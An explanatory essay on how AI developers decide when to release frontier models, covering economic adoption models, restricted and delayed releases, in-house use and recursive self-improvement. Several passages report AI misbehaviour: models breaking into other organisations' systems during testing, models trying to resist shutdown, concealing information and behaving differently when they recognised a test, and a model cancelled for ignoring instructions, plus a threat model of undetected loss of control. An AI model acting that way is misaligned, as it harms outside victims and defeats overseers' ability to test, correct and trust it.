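Competition makes it harder for developers to act on what they learn. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, left in 2024 and complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Nolan reports in Fortune that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, OpenAI never gave it the 20% of computing power it had promised. These complaints concern one company, and Leike left in a dispute. But they fit with OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update although some of its expert testers had doubts.

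One company's release also puts pressure on the others. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a "starting gun" that massively increased the use of language models and spending on them. He also argues that companies' habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready affects what everyone else does. If he is right, a policy meant to give society more time may have brought powerful AI closer. In 2023, OpenAI itself listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the dangers that could make it change its deployment plans.

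It is unclear how much of the race ChatGPT caused. Companies would have competed for researchers and investment anyway, and Google already had strong language models. But it is hard to imagine that Anthropic would have committed to buying roughly $900 billion of computing capacity without public demand.

Anthropic argues that competition can spread good practices too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits choose the company because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes this effect but points out that to produce it, Anthropic also has to race towards more powerful AI, which encourages others to race.

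Developers sometimes halt a release despite competitive pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Waiting is easier, though, for a company that already has another strong model on sale.

### Why Ilya Sutskever changed his mind

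Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. The new company planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, without selling weaker products first. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would keep his researchers out of the "rat race", in which companies have to make difficult trade-offs to stay in the market.

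But he had become less sure of the plan. "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance," he said. He argued that even most people who work on AI can't imagine what a much more powerful system would be like, and that reading an essay about one has far less effect than seeing it do something. He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety.

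Sutskever's new view carries some weight because it went against his company's strategy, though he said only that it might affect the company's plans. He had also never intended to release a superintelligence to everyone at once. He said the release would be gradual even after a straight shot, and that the question was what to release first.

Developers can show people a powerful model without releasing it. A demonstration could persuade a legislator that a model can find security holes in a bank's software, though it wouldn't show how the public would use the model.

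Patel favored gradual release for a different reason. Aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason for AI to be different. The comparison works well for faults that people can see and that do limited damage. It works less well for an AI system that might behave well until it has enough power to resist being fixed, or whose failure could prevent engineers from improving the next one.

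### An economic model in which waiting brings information

Two economic models help show when release is worth the risk. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might prove harmful. In their model, every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster at some unknown date. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

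People become more confident that the technology is safe the longer nothing goes wrong. In the researchers' example, the chance that it is dangerous starts at 20%, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A sector should switch when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology causes its disaster, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is the total future loss, in today's money, from being stuck with it. At the start of the example, μ is 0.2, λ is 0.05 and η is 0.5, so their product is 0.005. A sector with an L of $100 billion should therefore wait until it would gain more than $500 million a year from the technology. As μ falls, the required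 gain also falls, and the sectors with the least to lose switch first.

With damage of between one and five times a sector's output, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and in almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8%. The best path is slower when the technology grows faster because the possible damage grows along with it. At the example's 4% discount rate, a permanent loss that grows by 3.8% a year is worth seven times as much today as one that grows by 2.6%.

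Acemoglu and Lensman's model depends heavily on a few uncertain numbers, and they warn readers to interpret it with caution. When the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster progress favours faster adoption rather than slower. A more robust result is that companies will adopt too quickly if they pay for only part of the harm they cause. They suggest taxing use of the technology or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

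When they argue for waiting, they also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. They consider this reasonable because people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. But they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, in which case trying the technology in a few sectors could make sense.

### An economic model in which use brings information

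In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans replaced Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls "lab learning", with "learning by doing", in which people discover harm only by using the technology. If a quarter of the economy adopts a harmful technology, there is a 25% chance of discovering the harm by the end of the first period, and if nobody adopts it, the harm isn't discovered.

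A two-year example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits each year, with a 30% chance that it also does $40 billion of harm each year, which people can stop by withdrawing it. The expected harm from a year of use is $12 billion, so the expected net loss is $2 billion.

If people can learn only from use, full release in the first year reveals whether the model is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it is safe and brings another $10 billion in the second year, which is worth $7 billion on average. Releasing it therefore gains $5 billion over the two years. If they wait, they know no more in the second year than in the first, so they never release it and gain nothing.

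Now suppose the only change is that researchers can find out during the first year without releasing the model. Waiting then avoids the $2 billion loss and still brings the $7 billion, so it is better than releasing at once.

The table also includes a version in which people can't withdraw a harmful model, so it does a net $30 billion of damage in the second year as well.

| How people learn | Can they withdraw it? | Release now | Wait a year |
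|---|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Yes | +$5 billion | $0 |
| Without use | Yes | +$5 billion | +$7 billion |
| Only from use | No | −$4 billion | $0 |
| Without use | No | −$4 billion | +$7 billion |

Full release is best only in the first row, where people have to use the model to learn about it and can withdraw it if it proves harmful. In that case, Gans's payoffs imply that release is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below

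(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where b is the yearly benefit, d is the yearly harm, and δ is the value today of a dollar next year. (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, which appears to be a slip.) Ignoring discounting, so that δ is 1, the limit in the example is 40%. Without any chance to learn, it would be 25%. The difference is how much extra risk the information is worth taking.

Both models can be partly right, because people learn about different harms in different ways. A developer can test whether an AI system helps people write malware without releasing it. Gans gives education as a harder case, because tests might show that AI makes students harder to assess but miss new ways of learning that develop later. Neither model fits an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful. Using it before then doesn't reveal the danger, and waiting helps only if researchers find a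 way to detect its actual goals.

That also limits what a pause can achieve. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, bases the case for a pause on what can be learned during it. A six-month pause could be very valuable if researchers used it to study a model's inner workings, but it would mostly postpone the same decision if everyone just waited.

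Gans's assumption that discovery rises in step with adoption probably favours wide release too much, because a few careful users can find a common fault. If releasing the model in the example to 5% of its users is enough to reveal whether it is harmful, the first year costs $0.1 billion on average and the total gain is $6.9 billion, compared with $5 billion for full release. Even if those users could never give the model up, the gain would be about $6.5 billion. When a few users are enough to reveal a harm, a developer could learn most of what it needs from a restricted release.

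### Harm before release in 2026

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. KTVU lists the main cases. In July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, Anthropic reported after reviewing 141,000 test runs that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August, Meta said its Muse model had reached the internet and hacked another company because of a configuration mistake during a cybersecurity test. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies during a test in May.

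All of this harm happened while developers or testers were running the models, not while customers were using a released product. The organisations the models broke into hadn't agreed to take part. Withholding the model from the public would not have protected Hugging Face. If a company's main safety decision is whether to release a model, that decision comes too late to prevent incidents like these.

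The incidents also complicate the usual advice to test models more before release. Developers need to test a model's hacking skills to know whether it is safe to release, but in these incidents the tests gave models a chance to attack real systems. More testing makes development safer only if the test environment can contain the model. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to secure their tests even if neither planned to release anything.

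This evidence still gives some support to iterative deployment, because the models caused trouble while people could stop them, and developers learned from it. But developers learned by increasing capability in steps and watching what happened, which did not require giving the public access to the models.

Outsiders nevertheless helped expose the incidents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible, and Google disclosed its incidents after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. These outsiders were a victim and a newspaper, so having more users would not necessarily have exposed the incidents sooner. In another case, the AI evaluator Transluce found that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently say which company's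 agents they were. It can be difficult even to establish which company should fix a model that acts outside its developer's systems.

### Amodei's call to pace development

Amodei (2026) has proposed making some safety decisions earlier. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, follows up his September call for the industry to slow down. He argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

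Amodei wants US law to require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally or selling it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Companies would have to report serious incidents publicly, and regulators could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. WPXI reports that he also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. Release would still need approval, but it would be one of several points at which someone could stop a model.

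Anthropic has already delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident caused the delay. The company is moving engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, though smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Amodei, describes two further measures. Anthropic has paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Such a delay would apply the idea behind iterative deployment inside the company by giving people time to study one model before it helps build the next.

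Slowing releases without slowing training would undermine part of OpenAI's case. The public would see less and less of what a company could do, and would have less time to prepare when a much stronger model appeared. Amodei's delay avoids some of this problem because it also applies to training. OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power they used for new models.

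Amodei considers a full pause in development impossible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He calls a six-week delay "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it.

Other companies may not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply. Start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam replied that such a law would help large companies that can afford many lawyers, and that nobody would control the regulators.

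Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. One day's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a longer pause, and the company still has to pay for the computing capacity it has ordered. When Anthropic went public in November, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. The Hindustan Times quoted him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Anthropic plans to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

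## Whether a developer can advance while withholding its best models

A developer that pauses a release, as Anthropic did in late 2026, can still use the model internally. Its engineers can use it to write code and its researchers can use it to plan experiments, while customers keep paying for older models. In 2026 several developers held back a model or some of its capabilities, and one company had never released anything. Their experience shows what a developer gives up when it limits public access.

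### Safe Superintelligence and its investors

Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has gone furthest in avoiding the public. When it raised about $2 billion in 2025, it had about 20 employees and a website with little more than a 223-word mission statement, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Job candidates had to put their phones in a signal-blocking box before entering the office. Investors nevertheless valued the company at $30 billion, six times its valuation the previous September, mainly because of Sutskever's reputation.

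When Nvidia announced its investment in SSI in July 2026, SSI had no product and had not given a public demonstration in two years. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected the deal to increase its computing capacity tenfold within 12 months. Nvidia agreed only after getting "rare access" to SSI's secret research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). Nvidia had to judge the research directly because SSI, unlike Anthropic, has no sales for an investor to look at.

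SSI has raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). That is a lot for a company without customers, but at its early 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend about as much on training, research and internal use in seven months. Sutskever thinks new ideas now matter more than using more data and chips, which would make a smaller budget less of a handicap. But he also said SSI had research worth scaling up and needed a big Nvidia computer to do it. If the research works, SSI will probably need much more money.

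Investors were also pressing for a product, and Globes reported in late August that SSI might soon unveil its first model. Sutskever had already become less sure about waiting until superintelligence to release anything. SSI has shown that a famous researcher can raise billions without users, but outsiders can't yet tell whether such a company can reach the frontier, because they have had no model to compare with Claude or ChatGPT.

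### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Financial Express, citing the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations for cybersecurity work, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, because of the model's capabilities.

A model that is good at finding security holes can help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Suppose a bank's software supplier uses such a model to find a flaw that lets strangers read customers' accounts. The supplier writes a fix and the bank installs it. If criminals get a similar model three months later, they can't use that flaw against the bank. The head start is little help to a bank that doesn't install the fix, and it ends as soon as another developer releases an equally capable model without the same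 limits.

Anthropic told investors that limiting Mythos may have cost it revenue in the short term, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. The loss can't have been severe. In the quarter when Glasswing began, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Anthropic was also short of chips, so it could serve customers of its other models with the capacity that a wider release of Mythos would have used. Withholding Mythos therefore probably cost Anthropic less than it would have cost a company with idle chips.

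The restriction did not keep this level of capability off the market for long. Anthropic later began selling Fable, and by early September it had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It released Fable 5.2 in November.

Restricted access also limits what a developer can learn. Security teams can describe a false alarm precisely and say whether a reported flaw was real, though they won't use the model like a criminal trying to avoid detection or a student who wants help with an essay. But some findings require no outside users. In its own tests, Anthropic found models that tried to resist being shut down or to conceal information, although some models behaved differently when they seemed to recognise a test.

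### How OpenAI divided access to Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI tried to sell its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, widely while limiting the model's strongest and most dangerous cyber functions to a small group. It was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* describes a phased release. Organisations in Daybreak, a cybersecurity programme that companies apply to join, got the model first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers in the following days.

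This arrangement preserves much more revenue than Glasswing's did, because an accountant who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't need the ability to break into a network. OpenAI can also see how ordinary customers use its best model and where it fails. But the public model still has the withheld skill, so someone who gets past the safeguards can use it, whereas a person outside Glasswing had no access to Mythos Preview at all.

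OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, before release because it frequently ignored instructions. One day later it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model that cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra, so it still had something new to sell. Mowshowitz's *AI #188* reports that OpenAI presented Sol as approaching Astra's quality. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for further training. A developer that cancels a product can therefore keep much of the value of its pre-training and try to correct the model's behaviour later.

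GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he continued to do most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5. He is only one user, but wide release is good at exposing this kind of fault, where a model scores well on hard problems but is tiresome to work with.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

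Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with benchmark results that put it near the frontier. It priced the model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, but restricted access at first. Mowshowitz wrote that without access it was far too early to judge the model. Independent users can't check whether a withheld model does as well on their own work as its published scores suggest.

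By mid-November, Google had also released a model called Neon. It scored 61 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. With three developers this close, any of them could lose customers by holding back a model for a few months.

Some results are easy to check without the model that produced them. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released, many with proofs in a formal language that a computer can verify. A mathematician can use a correct proof without knowing how the model found it. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors, so specialists still need to check those.

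Publishing results this way can bring some of a model's benefits to people who can't use it. Mathematics is unusually suited to this, because a finished proof contains the evidence that it is correct. A withheld model's advice on running a hospital would be much harder to assess from a document, since somebody would have to try it. Readers of the proofs also can't find out what happens when a million people ask the model their own questions.

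### When a model may be too valuable to sell

All these developers limited access at least partly because of safety concerns or unreliability. A developer might also withhold its best model to make more money.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* bases the case for withholding a model on how close the competition is. If one or two developers have a long lead, they can sell access to their models at a large profit. If several developers are level, competition pushes down the price of access, and most of the profit goes to companies that own the chips or build the best products. A developer with a narrow lead might do better to keep its best model and use it to build products that rivals can't match.

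Suppose a developer has a model that can maintain a complete accounting system. If it sells access, every accounting software company can use the model to improve its own product. If it instead keeps the model to itself, it can launch an accounting service and compete against companies that have only last year's models. The public would still pay to use some of the model's capabilities through that service, but without direct access to the model.

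A developer that withheld its best models would have to give up a large existing business. Big Technology expects this to "demolish" API revenue at a time when AI companies want to impress stock market investors. The developer also couldn't build products for every industry at once. While it worked on accounting, a rival could sell a nearly equal model to every other industry.

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* takes the idea further and imagines developers running their own trading firms or drug companies. The essay assumes that the total value of a trading advantage is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. An advantage worth V to a single firm would then be worth V/n in total to n firms, and V/n² to each. For an advantage worth $10 billion, the figures would be:

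| Firms with the advantage | Total value | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 4 | $2.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

On this assumption, a developer with a profitable trading model would lose three quarters of the model's value by sharing it with one competitor. Selling the model to every trading firm would make the advantage almost worthless. But this applies to contests where one side gains because the other doesn't know something. If two hospitals use the same model to read scans, the second hospital's use doesn't make the first one's readings less accurate.

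Trading is also too small to pay for frontier AI on its own. By the essay's figures, the whole industry earns about $200 billion a year in net trading revenue. Anthropic's committed payments for a single year would use up more than a third of that. A drug company could eventually earn a lot, but clinical trials take years.

There is little evidence that developers have started withholding their best models. The essay mentions rumours that SSI trades internally, and Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, a company that could help it discover drugs. Rumours are weak support, and a developer can buy a biology company without planning to stop selling its models.

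Withholding a model also prevents rivals from distilling it and companies that would build products on it from collecting customers' reactions to it. Cursor, for instance, can offer another developer's model in its editor and see which changes programmers prefer. According to the essay, open competitors are likely to catch up with the frontier within 6 to 12 months, partly through distillation. But in mid-November, Mowshowitz reported a very large gap between open and closed models on Artificial Analysis, with no open model yet in Fable's class. Copying may then be a weaker reason to withhold a model than the essay suggests.

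### How much AI speeds up its own development

A developer might gain most from a withheld model by using it to build the next one. Each improvement could make later improvements easier, a process called recursive self-improvement. In the full form of this process, an AI system would design and train its successor without people. If a company reached that point a few months before its rivals and kept the system to itself, its lead could grow quickly.

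Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that this loop is the core of the company's business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI was already speeding up the company's research, but that full self-improvement was "not there yet" and "not inevitable".

Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers produced about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The figure comes from Anthropic and, like the company's other counts of code, doesn't measure discoveries. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes outside experts' doubts.

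Coding is also only part of the job. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* lists the other people involved: data scientists who work on theory, engineers who scale up small experiments, staff who find or generate training data, and safety teams who check the results. Some of this work is harder to automate than the rest, and the slowest part could delay everything else.

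Anthropic said in the amended prospectus that it might soon reach its threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The warning was about future models, and Anthropic had not found that any current model reached the threshold. It admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice when development sped up, and might miss it again. It also said it did not expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight.

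If Mowshowitz's reading is right, Anthropic thinks its business depends on closing the loop, but it can't currently say how to do so both completely and safely. As long as people have to check the work, the speed of checking will limit how far a developer can get ahead by using a model it withholds.

A developer can also use a model in-house while offering it to customers. Anthropic's engineers use Claude, as do millions of other people. Withholding a model adds a benefit only if it frees scarce chips for research or stops rivals from using the model to speed up their own work.

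### Experiments still need chips

A model can suggest many ways to improve training, but someone has to run experiments to find out which ones work, and the important experiments may need thousands of chips for days. How much faster research becomes depends on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Two simple formulas show how much this matters. Let L be the amount of research work that people and AI do, and C the computing power available for experiments, with both equal to 1 today. If ideas and experiments are poor substitutes, the speed of progress might be

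2 / (1/L + 1/C)

If one can replace the other more easily, it might be

√(L × C)

Both formulas give a speed of 1 today, but they diverge once AI does more of the research.

| Research work (L) | Computing power (C) | Speed if substitutes are poor | Speed if substitutes are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

Under the first formula, research can never become more than twice as fast without more chips, however many AI researchers a company has. A company with ten times today's research work would gain far more by doubling its chips than by increasing the work another tenfold. Under the second formula, adding AI researchers continues to speed up research. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. AI might also find ways to learn the same thing from smaller experiments, which would have the same effect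 as raising C.

Under the first formula, a long period of secrecy is hard to sustain because a developer would need more chips, and therefore more money from customers or investors. Under the second, it has more reason to move chips from customers to its own AI researchers, but it would still need someone to pay for the chips it already had.

### Erdil and Barnett's case for the wider economy

The best-known argument against the focus on research is *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett for the research organisation Epoch AI. They think AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work across the economy.

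They argue that deliberate research and development explains less of past economic growth than people tend to assume. Workers also became more productive because they had more machines and buildings, and because firms found better ways to operate. Even fully automating research would therefore leave out much of what makes an economy richer.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that researchers do much more than think. A medical scientist handles samples, runs equipment, supervises staff and deals with other departments. An AI system that could replace the scientist entirely would need a wide range of abilities that it could also use in many other jobs. They therefore expect AI to automate a great deal of other work before, or while, it fully automates research. AI research is also limited by the computing power and data that experiments need.

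US employees earn more than $10 trillion a year, while the country spends around $1 trillion on research and development. An AI system that did a tenth of all paid work would do work worth as much as the entire research and development budget. To reach that market, a developer has to put its models into many workplaces, which it can't do while keeping them secret.

Market size is a poor guide to the value of AI research, though. If AI speeds up that research, the result is a better model that can do more of the $10 trillion of ordinary work. A developer could accept Erdil and Barnett's view of which markets are largest and still keep its best model in-house for six months to build a better one. Their argument is much stronger against withholding models permanently than against delaying release.

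In-house businesses don't contradict them either, because trading and drug manufacture are part of the wider economy. *How the AI Labs Make Profit* credits conversations with Erdil for two of its examples. The disagreement is about who would apply the models. A developer that wanted to keep the whole gain would have to enter and learn one industry after another, while one that sells access can leave that to its customers.

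### Who controls a model that nobody else can use

Even if a developer found it profitable to keep its best models to itself, the result might be bad for the rest of society. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, describes two dangers in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The first is that a company could use AI to speed up its own research until it was far ahead of everyone else, and governments might not notice because the company had released nothing. It might then have enough economic or political power to escape democratic control. The second is that the company could lose control of the AI system without outsiders knowing.

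Secrecy can also leave people with an outdated idea of what AI can do. A government that judges AI by the chatbots its officials use could write laws for systems that are already a year behind the best ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken against withholding AI from the public. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview that Big Technology quotes. "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." The statement fits OpenAI's usual practice of selling its models widely, but it does not bind the company. OpenAI has since published work by a mathematics model that the public can't use.

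Few people decide what happens to a withheld model. At Anthropic, a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The Trust acts as a check on the founders' power, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he regards it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

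Release does less to spread power than Altman's words suggest. A customer who uses Claude or ChatGPT only rents access, and the developer can raise the price or close the account. Publishing the weights would spread control much further, but irreversibly. Giving everyone a skill such as breaking into computer systems could also be worse than leaving it with a few companies that governments can watch.

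Outsiders can learn about a model without being able to use it. OpenAI has begun to let some evaluators examine its systems from inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that it has also published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time, and suggested that others could use this measure to follow progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a lower number means better prediction. A government could use it to spot sudden undisclosed progress, but it would not help a teacher decide what homework to set. The figures are useful only if the company keeps publishing them honestly.

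### The four functions under each kind of release

The table compares four ways to handle a developer's best model. In a delayed release, the company first uses the model itself and opens it to the public some months later.

| Function | Internal use only | Restricted release | Delayed release | Broad release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for training | Weak: investors or another business must cover the cost, and in-house profits are unproven | Partial: several thousand large customers could pay much of the bill, but they are hard to pick in advance | Mostly kept: older models earn money meanwhile, unless a rival sells a better one | Strong: customers can start small and spend more later, though serving them takes chips from research |
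| Data for improvement | Limited: staff leave detailed records, but their requests are unlike the public's | Useful but narrow: expert users give good feedback on a small range of tasks, if contracts allow training on it | Mostly kept: comments on older models still help, but methods that need live reactions must wait | Most varied: the public asks for everything, though its ratings can mislead and many business records are off limits |
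| Finding strengths and weaknesses | Good for common faults in long tasks, poor for rare faults and for misuse by strangers | Better for specialist skills, because experts can check results, but few partners behave like attackers | Good in two stages: staff find common faults first, and the public finds rarer ones later | Best for rare faults that people can see, but hidden harms stay hidden and some damage is permanent |
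| Social and economic change | Very little: people can only react to published results or demonstrations | Some: chosen organisations can prepare defences, while everyone else waits | Delayed: people gain time to prepare only if the developer tells them what is coming | Most: people reorganise their work through daily use, but some suffer harm before society adapts |
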